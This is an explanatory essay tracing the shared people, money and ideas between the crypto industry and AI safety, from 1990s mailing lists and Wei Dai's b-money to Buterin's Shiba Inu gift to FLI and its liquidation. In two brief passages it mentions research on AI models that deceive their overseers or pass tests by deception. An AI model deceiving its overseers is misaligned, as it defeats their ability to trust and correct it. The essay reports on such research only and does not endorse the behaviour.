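# The cryptocurrency industry and AI safety: shared people, money and arguments

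## What are the crypto industry and the AI-safety community?

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave away a huge holding of memecoins, digital tokens whose price depends on a joke or a fad. Part of it went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that works on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. FLI's revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to about $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

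The donor came from the crypto industry, which includes the companies, investors, publications and users involved with cryptocurrencies and blockchains. (Crypto relies on cryptography, an older field that studies the mathematics of codes and digital signatures.) The charity belongs to the AI-safety community, the researchers and advocates who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The two groups share some people, money and arguments, but most of their daily work is unrelated.

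### Blockchains, tokens and exchanges

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep at once, usually with no bank or company in charge of a master copy. To pay Bob, Alice signs the payment with a private key, a secret number that only she holds, and sends it to the network. Other computers check the signature and confirm that she has the money, and one of them adds the payment to a batch called a block. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old payment breaks the links that follow. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, calls such ledgers "tamper evident and tamper resistant" and rejects the popular claim that they can never be changed. Someone who controls more than half of the resources used to make new blocks can replace recent ones, at great expense.

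The network rewards people with new currency for adding blocks. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started in 2009. It gives new bitcoins to "miners", whose machines race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. Ethereum worked the same way until 2022. It now relies on "validators", who lock up some of its currency as a deposit and lose part of that deposit if they cheat.

A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs on the network's computers. Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether, launched in July 2015. According to *What is Ethereum?*, the project's introduction for newcomers, it was founded to move digital cash, as Bitcoin does, and also to run programs that can hold money and pay it out. A contract might release a payment after a certain date without a bank or lawyer, but it runs as written even if its author made a mistake. In 2016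 an attacker exploited a flaw in a contract called the DAO and took ether worth $50 million according to the NIST guide, or $60 million according to Ethereum. A clear majority of users then agreed to move to a new version of the chain that returned the funds, so people can overrule the code if enough of them want to.

In the broad sense, a token is any tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, including bitcoin and ether. A new token does not need a new network, because a short smart contract on an existing one is enough to issue it. As a result, there are thousands of tokens, including memecoins, which are often based on jokes. *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, compares memecoins to collectibles: people buy them for entertainment and social interaction, speculation sets the price, and the coins have little or no use. The SEC took the same view in March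 2026, when it classed memecoins as "digital collectibles" and not as securities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* (2026). Federal securities law therefore does not protect people who buy them.

A large holding of memecoins is hard to value because of liquidity, which is how much of an asset the owner can sell without pushing its price down sharply. In the same week of May 2021, Buterin sent more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other meme tokens, to a Covid relief fund in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, put their estimated worth at $1.2 billion. An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of coins by the latest price. If few buyers are waiting, the first large sale drives down the price of the rest, and the charity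 ends up with much less than the estimate.

People mostly buy and sell tokens on exchanges, which are companies where customers trade tokens for dollars or other tokens. Many exchanges also hold their customers' tokens. This brings back the trusted middleman that Bitcoin's design had removed, because the customer now has a claim on a company, and the value of that claim depends on the company's finances. Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to AI-safety work, co-founded the exchange FTX in 2019. It went bankrupt in November 2022.

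### Why some of them got rich so young

Early holders bought bitcoin at a small fraction of its later price. It fell to $300 after the bubble of 2013, according to Fortune (2024). On 3 December 2026 it traded at around $52,800 after losing 12% in 24 hours, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bitcoin plunges 12% to below $53,000 after tech giants back quantum-resistant encryption*. Someone who bought $10,000 of bitcoin at $300 and held it would have had about $1.76 million that day.

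Founders could do even better. The founders of a blockchain can keep some of its tokens for themselves at the start, and the tokens may trade publicly as soon as the network runs. The founder of an ordinary software company usually waits years for a buyer or a stock-market listing before turning shares into cash. Youth was also less of a handicap than in banking, because the technology was too new for anyone to have decades of experience in it. Buterin was 19 when he published the white paper proposing Ethereum in 2013. He and his co-founders crowdfunded the project in 2014 and launched it in 2015. In April 2022, when he was 28, Fortune (2022) called him the "world's youngest crypto billionaire". All the ether in existence was worth about $187 billion on 3 December 2026.

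People who make money this way tend to get it before they have a foundation, a staff or settled charities, so anyone with a worked-out view of where it should go has a chance to influence them. Their fortunes can also shrink before they give them away. BNN Bloomberg reported in *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) that bitcoin fell further on 4 December, towards $50,000, and the crypto market lost another $100 billion. Investors were selling tokens whose encryption they thought advances in AI might crack.

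### AI safety and its neighbours

AI safety covers technical research, such as ways of checking whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and advocacy for laws and treaties. Some of it concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. AI is one possible source of existential risk, and the other usual candidates are nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Plenty of AI safety work deals with lesser disasters. If an AI system helped a terrorist release a disease that killed a million people, that would be a terrible failure of AI safety, but humanity would recover.

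Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members typically compare causes before they compare charities. The funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes using three tests: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money already goes to it, and how far more money would help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These tests help explain why some people move from malaria to AI. Hardly anyone was funding AI-safety research in 2015, so the cause scored very well on neglect, and people who thought the danger was real would also have scored it high on importance. Its score on the third test is less certain, because it is much harder to tell whether a grant has made future AI safer than whether a vaccine works.

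Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made today will affect whether they live at all and how well. If so, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is very valuable. Critics usually doubt that anyone can foresee effects over thousands of years, and they distrust calculations in which a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous population outweighs helping people in need today.

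The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, an internet forum where people first worked out many arguments about AI risk. Its members are united more by an interest in how to reason under uncertainty, and a liking for explicit probabilities, than by a shared moral creed.

A person can easily hold one of these views without the others, though many people hold several and outsiders often treat them as one doctrine. Someone who gives a tenth of her income for malaria nets is an effective altruist even if she thinks AI risk is science fiction. An engineer who expects dangerous AI within ten years can work on safety for his children's sake, with no opinion about the distant future. A longtermist might decide that speeding up technology does the most good for the future, and so oppose most of what AI-safety groups ask for. Some rationalists have read the arguments on LessWrong and found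 them weak, and others accept the arguments but give nothing to charity.

The AI-safety organisations differ in the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, exists to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, according to its *Transparency and Financials*. FLI, founded in 2014, campaigns and funds research on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, builds the Claude AI models and presents safety as its purpose. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and has funded AI-safety work since 2015.

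That last fortune is a reason to doubt that crypto created AI safety. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). The couple has given more than $4 billion through Coefficient Giving. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the causes it has supported include global health, animal rights, the EA community and AI safety.

### Five kinds of link

Someone who calls AI safety "tied to crypto" may mean that the two share people, money, ideas, media attention or political methods. Writers often don't distinguish between these links, but one kind of link does not prove another.

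The two communities share people such as Buterin, who works on Ethereum and also writes about AI risk. They also share money, which is easier to trace. MIRI's list of donors who have each given at least $500,000 includes Buterin and three anonymous investors in Ethereum, one of whom gave in 2026. But a large gift does not necessarily give the donor influence. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Finances* page names Buterin as the charity's largest donor "by far" and says he has no role, formal or informal, in its decisions. The only donor it names as an exception is Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, because he sits on FLI's board. This is FLI's own account, so it deserves some caution, but the terms of Buterin's gift support it. The donation was unconditional and served partly as an endowment, so FLI has little need to please him to secure another gift. In 2024 FLI spent about $17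 million, took in $85,000 from individual and new donors and drew the difference from the endowment. It describes 2025 in similar terms.

Many people in crypto distrust systems that a single company or government can switch off, and they bring the same distrust to AI. They tend to favour open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some support effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Buterin's programme, d/acc, would speed up defensive and decentralizing technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Crypto has therefore supplied ideas to opposing camps in the argument over AI. Ideas may also have gone the other way. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a post on an effective-altruist forum, credits members of that movement with encouraging him to sell his memecoins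 and give the money away. However, its writer had no connection with anyone involved and pieced the story together.

Media attention is probably the weakest evidence of the five. BNN Bloomberg filed its report on AI and encryption under cryptocurrency markets because prices had moved. A publication can run many such stories without sharing a funder or an opinion with anyone in AI safety.

Political method is the link that most often misleads, because it was the AI industry that learned from crypto. Fairshake is crypto's super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It and its affiliates went into the 2024 elections with more than $85 million. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen, who argued that other industries had rewarded friendly politicians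 and threatened hostile ones before, but that none had raised so much for it directly from corporations. Technology executives and investors then copied the model. Their network, Leading the Future, has more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, which puts it on the other side from many AI-safety advocates. AI money also funds opposing campaigns. White, who tracks political spending by both industries and finds that they share backers and operatives, counted nearly $10 million from two AI super PACs spending against each other in a single New York congressional primary.

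## Where did the two communities' shared people and ideas come from?

Many of the people crypto and AI safety share met on two email lists in the 1990s, before either field had much money. Members of the Cypherpunks list wanted everyone to have strong cryptography, so that governments and companies could not watch what people did. Members of the Extropians list were transhumanists, who hope that technology will extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. The forum post *a double feature on the extropians* describes the Extropians as libertarians and techno-optimists, and credits them with a lot of influence on today's effective altruists and rationalists.

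### Who was on the lists

Six members matter most here. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on PGP, an email encryption program. Nick Szabo is the computer scientist who came up with smart contracts, and Wei Dai is a computer engineer and cryptographer. The other three are better known for their writing about the future: the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a browsable archive of about 130,000 messages, includes all six among the notable Extropians. Its list is copied from Wikipedia, which is weak evidence, but documents from the time confirm most of the names.

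In 1998 Hanson organised an online debate about the Singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that technology will soon create minds greater than ours and that nobody can see far past that point. The invitation list in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes Bostrom, Finney, Szabo and Yudkowsky. Not everyone invited necessarily took part, but Finney did, with a message to the Extropians that September about Vinge's timing. Dai is not on the invitation list, but *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that he posted to both mailing lists, starting a Cypherpunks thread on digital pseudonyms on 22 September 1997 and an Extropians thread called "tunneling through the Singularity" two days later.

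Some Extropians thought the future they wanted would need electronic cash. According to *Digital Cash*, a chapter of a history of Bitcoin's forerunners, Szabo moved to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, David Chaum's electronic-money company, while Finney tried to interest other Extropians in electronic cash. *B-money (And BitTorrent)*, another chapter, places Szabo and Dai in both communities. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Szabo was still talking about smart contracts at the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference.

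Yudkowsky used the Extropians as a model for his own organisation. In about September 1999 he asked the list, in a message titled *History of ExI and Foresight?*, how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, had found their first funders and volunteers. He added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. The following year he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. His email signature at the time included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

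Nobody can properly reconstruct the earliest contacts, because the Extropians list began as a club for paying members who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders, and its first years went unarchived. Yudkowsky (1999) expressed horror at the missing archives in *Re: Nextropians*. Later recollections fill some of the gap but can be overstated. Max More, who founded the Extropian movement, wrote in a comment on Roots of Progress that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. There is no proof of that, and nobody has identified the inventor or inventors who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

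### Dai's b-money

The best-documented link between the lists and Bitcoin is a short proposal that Dai announced to the Cypherpunks in November 1998. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Dai was so private that Tim May, a leading Cypherpunk, did not know whether he was a man or a woman.

May had imagined "crypto-anarchy", a society whose members are untraceable, so that nobody can threaten them with violence and government becomes, in the words of Dai's *b-money*, "permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary". Untraceable people would still want to trade, and they could not go to a bank or a court. Dai's proposal was meant to replace both. In its simpler version, every participant keeps a separate copy of everyone's account:

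1. To create money, someone solves a computing problem that is useless in itself but whose cost is easy to estimate, and broadcasts the answer. Everyone then credits her account with the cost of the work, measured in a standard basket of commodities. If the problem takes 100 hours of computing, and 100 hours cost as much as three baskets, she gets three units.
2. To pay Bob, Alice broadcasts a signed message with the amount. Everyone moves that amount from her account to his, unless she has too little, in which case they ignore the message.
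3. To make a contract, the parties choose an arbitrator, and all of them sign. Each also states the most that he or she would pay for breaking the contract, and everyone moves those sums into a special account. In Dai's sample contract, a buyer offers 100 units for the solution to a problem. The buyer puts up 200 units as a guarantee, the seller 1,000 and the arbitrator 500.
4. If the contract ends peacefully, the parties broadcast their agreement and get their deposits back, minus any damages they have settled on.
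5. If even the arbitrator can't settle a dispute, each party broadcasts its evidence and the damages it thinks fair. Every participant then reaches a verdict and changes his own copy of the accounts to match.

That last step is weak because two honest people may reach different verdicts, and then their copies no longer agree. Dai's own objection was that this version is impractical, because it needs a broadcast channel that nobody can jam and that carries each message to everyone at the same moment. Without one, Alice could promise the same money to Bob and to Carol, and half the network would hear about Bob first while the other half heard about Carol.

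In his more practical version, a smaller group of computers, called servers, keeps the accounts. After a payment, the people involved check with a random sample of servers that it went through. Each server puts down a deposit, which it can lose if someone proves misconduct, much as Ethereum's validators do today. The servers must also regularly publish their records, so users can check their own balances and confirm that the total doesn't exceed all the money ever created. This prevents the servers from secretly creating money for themselves, even if they all conspire.

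Dai never wrote the software. When the author Dominic Frisby asked why on LessWrong (*All of frizzers's Comments + Replies*), Dai said that the design was incomplete and that he had become "somewhat disillusioned with cryptoanarchy" by the time he finished describing it. He also hadn't expected such a system to attract anyone beyond a few hardcore cypherpunks.

Ten years later, Satoshi wrote to Dai. The messages in *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* start on 22 August 2008, when Satoshi asked what year b-money had come out so that he could cite it. He guessed 2006. B-money became the first reference in the Bitcoin paper. Satoshi told Dai that Bitcoin "expands on your ideas into a complete working system", but he also said that he had learned of b-money from Adam Back, whose own invention, hashcash, was a forerunner of Bitcoin mining. Back recalls getting the reference added. As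 Dai understands it, Satoshi worked out the idea independently and credited him afterwards, which seems more likely than that Bitcoin grew out of b-money.

At the time, Finney described Bitcoin as two separate ideas: a way for computers all over the world to agree on one database with nobody in charge, and a form of money like b-money that runs on top of it. He thought the database was arguably the harder part, and b-money had left it unsolved.

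The designs also differ in how they treat the money supply. Dai wanted a unit of b-money to keep a steady value against the basket of commodities. He explained in 2014 that he had held mainstream views on monetary policy and had never imagined that someone would deliberately fix a currency's total supply. Satoshi fixed Bitcoin's supply at 21 million coins, so growing demand could push up the price enormously. A currency that kept a steady value, as Dai intended, would not have given its early holders fortunes to donate to AI safety.

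### Bitcoin on LessWrong

By 2009 several of the old Extropians had moved to new websites. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and Finney followed him there and then followed Yudkowsky to LessWrong. Finney wrote a few hundred comments there but only one full post, "Dying Outside", about his diagnosis with the paralysing disease ALS. It was the site's most upvoted post for many years, according to Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 1*. Finney, the first person after Satoshi to make a Bitcoin transaction, died in August 2014.

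Dai wrote on LessWrong mainly about decision theory, ethics and AI. When Satoshi emailed him in January 2009 that Bitcoin was running, he paid little attention, because by then LessWrong interested him more than the Cypherpunks did. He only started mining in 2011, after reading about Bitcoin on LessWrong. Dai wrote in *Look for the Next Tech Gold Rush?* that he had spent about $200 on a graphics card and perhaps $100 on electricity, and that the proceeds were worth around six figures by July 2014. He thought he could have been a thousand times richer if he had started two years earlier.

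Other members had the same opportunity, since the site was discussing Bitcoin in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that a coin would be worth at least $10,000 if Bitcoin replaced a fair-sized national currency, and put the probability of that between zero and 0.1%. To be careful, he halved the value to $5,000, and he took 0.05% as the probability. Those figures give an expected value of $2.50 a coin, but he misplaced a decimal point and got $25. Even $2.50 was well above the market price, but Gwern said he was short of money and not confident enough in his analysis to risk more than some electricity and time.

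In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that rationalists could hardly have asked for an easier test of their claim to make better decisions than other people. The opportunity was visible mostly to "libertarian programmers willing to dabble in crazy ideas", and many of the first people to see it were LessWrong regulars. In his readers' survey, 9% had made at least $1,000 from crypto by December 2017. Among readers who had come from LessWrong, 15% had, and 3% had made more than $100,000. He gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the posts recommending Bitcoin and looked up how to buy some, but found the instructions tedious and gave up. His father took his advice to buy ether in 2016 and multiplied his money by a hundred.

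Readers chose whether to answer the survey and reported their own profits, and those who got rich may have been more likely to reply. There is also no matching figure for a group such as Californian programmers who had never heard of LessWrong, so nobody can tell how much the site itself contributed. The gap between 15% and 9% suggests that being around the early discussions helped a bit, but most people who read them didn't act on them.

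The few who did well still made a difference to the community's institutions. In a later speech, *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked crypto donors for much of the support that MIRI and other favourite organisations had received. Before there was much crypto wealth, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an important backer. He gave money to MIRI in the 2000s, when few rich people took AI safety seriously. In 2014 his foundation awarded Buterin a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to build things instead of going to university. Thiel funds many unconventional people, however, so this is better evidence of his willingness to back strange ideas early than of any plan to connect the two communities.

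### Shared habits of thought

Bitcoin and AI risk both appealed to people willing to act on an argument even when its conclusion sounded silly. Gwern's calculation used expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. The blogger Mencius Moldbug had advised buying a few coins on similar grounds, but no more than ten. Ten coins cost about $10 in early 2011 and were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote, so buying them made sense for anyone who thought the chance of that outcome was better than 1 in 11,600.

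Alexander noticed that people reason the same way about superintelligent AI, arguing that the size of the far future makes up for how hard it is to affect. He conceded that such bets lose almost every time. Bitcoin may also have made them look better than they are, because people remember the long shot that paid off and forget the other currencies and start-ups that failed. The cases also differ. A $10 bet on Bitcoin can't lose more than $10, and anyone can look up how it turned out, whereas a donor to AI safety may never learn whether the money helped. But many people who work on AI safety think the danger is quite likely, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by a huge number.

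Both groups also tend to assume that someone will attack whatever they build. Dai's design for b-money required servers to put down a deposit, rather than trusting them to be honest. AI-safety researchers similarly try to design tests that would still work on a model trying to pass them by deception. In 2012 Dai published a LessWrong post titled "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" On that site, a "friendly" AI meant one that shares human values.

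The shared interest in incentives is clearest in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If a contract paying $1 when a bill passes trades at 30 cents, the price is an estimate that the bill has a 30% chance, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. Finney wrote some of the first good online posts about these markets. In 2000, Hanson proposed a form of government based on them, which he calls futarchy, in which voters decide what they want and betting markets are used to choose the policies that would achieve it.

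This requires conditional markets, in which a bet only counts if a particular policy goes ahead. For example, a school board considering whether to hire reading tutors could set up contracts that pay $1 for every percentage point of pupils who pass next June's reading test. The contracts would trade in two markets, one that counts only if the board hires the tutors and one that counts only if it doesn't. If the price is $71 in the first market and $66 in the second, traders seem to expect tutors to raise the pass rate by five points. Under futarchy, the board would then hire the tutors, and everyone in the no-tutors market would get a refund.

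Suppose Ann thinks the tutors are overrated and expects a pass rate of 68% with them. She sells a contract for $71. If the board hires the tutors and she is right, she pays out $68 and keeps $3. If the board decides against them, her trade is cancelled and she neither gains nor loses. She can therefore estimate the pass rate with the tutors without having to guess what the board will do.

The same prices could appear even if tutors were useless. The board might hire them only in years when tax revenue is high, when 71% of pupils pass anyway because the schools can afford smaller classes. In years when revenue is low, 66% pass. Traders who understood this would still price the contracts at $71 and $66. The board can remove much of the problem by promising in advance to follow the prices, since its decision then no longer depends on its budget. A tutoring company could also buy contracts to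 push up the price in the tutors market. Hanson replies that manipulation gives other traders an easy profit, but this is a poor answer in a market with too few other traders, such as one with a dozen participants.

Crypto developers like futarchy partly because a smart contract can hold the bets and cancel the void ones without a bookmaker. Someone still has to enter the result in the contract, such as how many pupils passed.

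### Who should be able to stop things?

The two communities disagree most deeply about central power. The distrust of off switches among people in crypto goes back to the cypherpunks, but many AI-safety advocates want governments to have an off switch for the most dangerous AI projects and to agree with each other on when to use it.

Dai has been involved in both communities, and his views on AI are far from the idea of a society in which government is permanently forbidden. In November 2025 he wrote on LessWrong that preventing an AI catastrophe means finding a way to "bypass or override markets", for instance through international agreements and bans. He was replying to someone who wanted AI power spread more widely and worried that investors would replace any laboratory head who slowed down. Dai pointed out that many small AI developers would still compete with one another, so spreading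 out the power might leave the pressure not to slow down in place or make it worse.

AI alone doesn't seem to explain why Wei Dai changed his mind about anarchy. He had lost some of his enthusiasm by 1998, six years before he says he first argued for pausing AI. But he also says that AI risk was his motive for writing Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code, in 1995. If so, one of the Cypherpunks was already building defences against AI three years before b-money. He gave this account decades later, though, and the timeline of his writings has nothing obviously related to AI before 1997.

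There are good arguments for and against giving an authority the power to stop AI research everywhere. Such an authority might become a permanent dictatorship, and governments might exempt their own military projects. But Bitcoin can do without an authority only because cheating is visible. If Alice spends the same coin twice, the network can compare the two payments and reject one. Other countries may not see a secret AI project, and they may be unable to undo the result. So a lot depends on whether people can find a way to check that everyone is holding back without giving one government or agency control of AI. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin looks for a decentralized answer that still takes superintelligence seriously, while Thiel has suggested that the technologies themselves have opposite political tendencies, calling crypto libertarian and AI communist.

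### One ideology?

Some critics think there is a common ideology behind these differences. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the word "TESCREAL" in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, it stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the Singularity safely, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's full argument in April 2024.

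Many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among people who now promise a utopia through AGI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) adds that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it will kill everyone are disagreeing within the same tradition.

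The history supports part of this. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were Extropians, and Yudkowsky studied the Extropy Institute before he started his own institute. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop faster, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

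Critics such as the writer Ozy Brennan and the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes object that Gebru and Torres treat separate and sometimes incompatible philosophies as one movement. The mailing lists give this objection some support, because belonging to the same list is weak evidence of agreement, especially when the members spent their time arguing. Effective altruism also has important roots elsewhere, among Oxford philosophers who around 2009 were asking people to give more to the world's poor. People also changed their minds. Yudkowsky was "heading for Singularity" in 1999 and now wants an international ban on building superintelligence, a ban Andreessen opposes. Grouping the two men together can explain why they talk about the same future, but it doesn't predict what either will ask a government to do.

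The acronym TESCREAL does not include crypto, although Finney, Szabo and Dai were Extropians as much as Bostrom was. If a shared origin were enough to make a shared ideology, there would be a good case for including Bitcoin.

Critics who make the eugenics argument also have to show more than the ancestry of the ideas. If prejudice affects which people an AI company expects to benefit, or whose complaints it ignores, critics can point to that in its present conduct. Huxley's opinions can't settle whether an AI system might escape human control. Gebru and Torres also argue, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can build a system for safety when its uses are undefined. That argument doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but a general-purpose AI has no defined set of uses to test for. Many people in AI safety share that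 worry, including some whom the acronym was meant to criticise.

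## How much AI-safety money has come from crypto?

Crypto donors have given AI-safety organisations well over half a billion dollars, most of it in May 2021. That month, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) Shiba Inu coins that brought in roughly $540 million, and he and an anonymous investor together gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about $20 million. By comparison, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 for what FLI describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

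FLI has spent its money slowly, so crypto's share of yearly AI-safety spending is much smaller than these gifts suggest. It was perhaps a third in 2022 and less than a tenth in 2025.

| Date | Donor and recipient | Asset | Value when given | Cash realised | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anonymous investor to MIRI | Ether | $1.01 million | Not stated | None stated |
| 2017 and other years before May 2021 | Buterin to MIRI | Not stated | Over $1 million | Not stated | None stated |
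| May 2021 | The same anonymous investor to MIRI | 3,001 MKR | Not stated | $15,592,829 | At most $2.5 million a year until 2024, the rest from 2025 |
| May 2021 | Buterin to MIRI | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 | Not stated | None stated |
| May 2021 | Buterin to FLI | Shiba Inu coins | About $665.8 million | About $540 million | None |
| February to August 2022 | FTX Future Fund to many recipients | Not stated | About $32 million for AI safety | Uncertain, because FTX collapsed that November | The bankruptcy estate could demand some of it back |

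### The gifts to MIRI

MIRI's gifts are the easiest to trace. The anonymous investor who gave it ether in 2017 gave it 3,001 MKR in 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. MKR holders can vote on how to run MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

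Buterin's 1,050 ether arrived unexpectedly the day before MIRI's announcement. It was MIRI's third-largest contribution up to then, behind the MKR and a 2020 grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Crypto prices boomed in 2017 and 2021 but were falling in late 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests the slump as one possible reason for the shortfall, because donors with crypto wealth have historically given a lot during booms. The fundraiser was still MIRI's largest ever. But the spending cap on the 2021 gift looks wise, since it made MIRI save some of that money for later years.

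### Why a large holding sells for less than its quoted price

The effect of low liquidity is easiest to see in a trading pool, which some crypto exchanges use. A pool is a smart contract that holds tokens and cash, and anyone can swap one for the other. In the most common design, the contract sets the price so that, ignoring fees, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same after every trade.

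Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, so the quoted price is $1. The pool keeps the product of these two numbers fixed at 100 trillion. A charity sells it 100 million tokens, which a newspaper would value at $100 million. The pool then holds 110 million tokens, so its cash must fall to 100 trillion divided by 110 million, or about $0.91 million. The charity gets the other $9.09 million, an average of 9 cents a token, and the next seller would get less than 1 cent. However many tokens the charity sold, it could never get more than $10 million, because that is all the cash in the pool.

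Selling in small pieces only helps if other people are buying. If the charity sells 1 million tokens, it gets about $909,000 and the price falls from $1 to 83 cents. If new buyers push the price back to $1 before each new sale, 100 such sales would raise about $91 million. If no buyers come, the 100 sales raise $9.09 million, the same as selling all 100 million tokens at once. Waiting for buyers is also risky, because a memecoin can lose most of its value in a week.

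### The Shiba Inu gift

The creator of Shiba Inu, who goes by Ryoshi, sent Buterin half of the coin's total supply, though Buterin had never asked for it. According to Fortune (2021), Ryoshi wrote that "there is no greatness without vulnerability" and argued that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. The gift was also good publicity. A Swedish trader told DL News, in *Vitalik’s $1bn crypto maze*, that several projects had made Buterin a large part-owner in the hope that people would take it as his approval.

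He usually sold such tokens quickly, but these had gone to a "cold" wallet, which he kept offline for safety. To get at them, he bought a $200 laptop, created a new cold wallet and moved his other money there first. He then gave some of the tokens away and destroyed most of the rest by sending them to an address that nobody can use. He estimated that the dog-themed tokens had been worth $7 billion on paper, but thought the market was so thin that "after you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it".

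FLI's share had a nominal value of about $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch. Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for it, which is a reasonable estimate for selling the coins all at once through a few trading pools. He later said FLI got about $500 million.

FLI's 2021 tax return suggests a slightly higher figure. It lists $670.5 million in contributions and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. If nearly all of that loss came from selling Buterin's coins for less than they were worth when FLI received them, FLI got about $542 million for them, or 81% of the nominal value.

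The return doesn't explain how FLI managed this, but FLI may have used methods similar to those used to sell the Shiba Inu coins that Buterin gave to Covid relief in India. The coin's price fell by a third after that donation, and the head of the exchange Crypto.com, quoted in Fortune, advised the Indian fund to sell slowly. The trading firm Wintermute volunteered to sell the coins at cost, and its chief executive thought it could recover about half of their paper value at best. Wintermute sold them in several batches on a mixture of exchanges and got $464 million from a gift quoted at just over $1 billion. The two recovery rates aren't really comparable, because the price was moving fast and FLI and the Indian fund may have valued their coins on different days.

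The cash came from the people who bought the coins. Many were small investors hoping the price would go up, and some were furious about the sales. One complained on the Indian fund's chat server that Shiba Inu investors' life savings were melting away.

### Where FLI's money went

FLI first announced that it would use the money for a $25 million programme of grants for reducing existential risk. In the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) thanked Buterin and the Shiba Inu community for making the programme possible. FLI also started fellowships in Buterin's name for PhD students working on AI safety. Buterin had expected the whole gift to raise at most $25 million, the size of the grants programme alone.

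Most of the money left the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2022. FLI began that year with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million, according to its accounts. It gave $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments. That loss was about twice what Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent on AI safety that year. The investments paid $4.4 million in dividends and interest, so they were probably mostly ordinary shares and bonds, which, like crypto, fell sharply in 2022.

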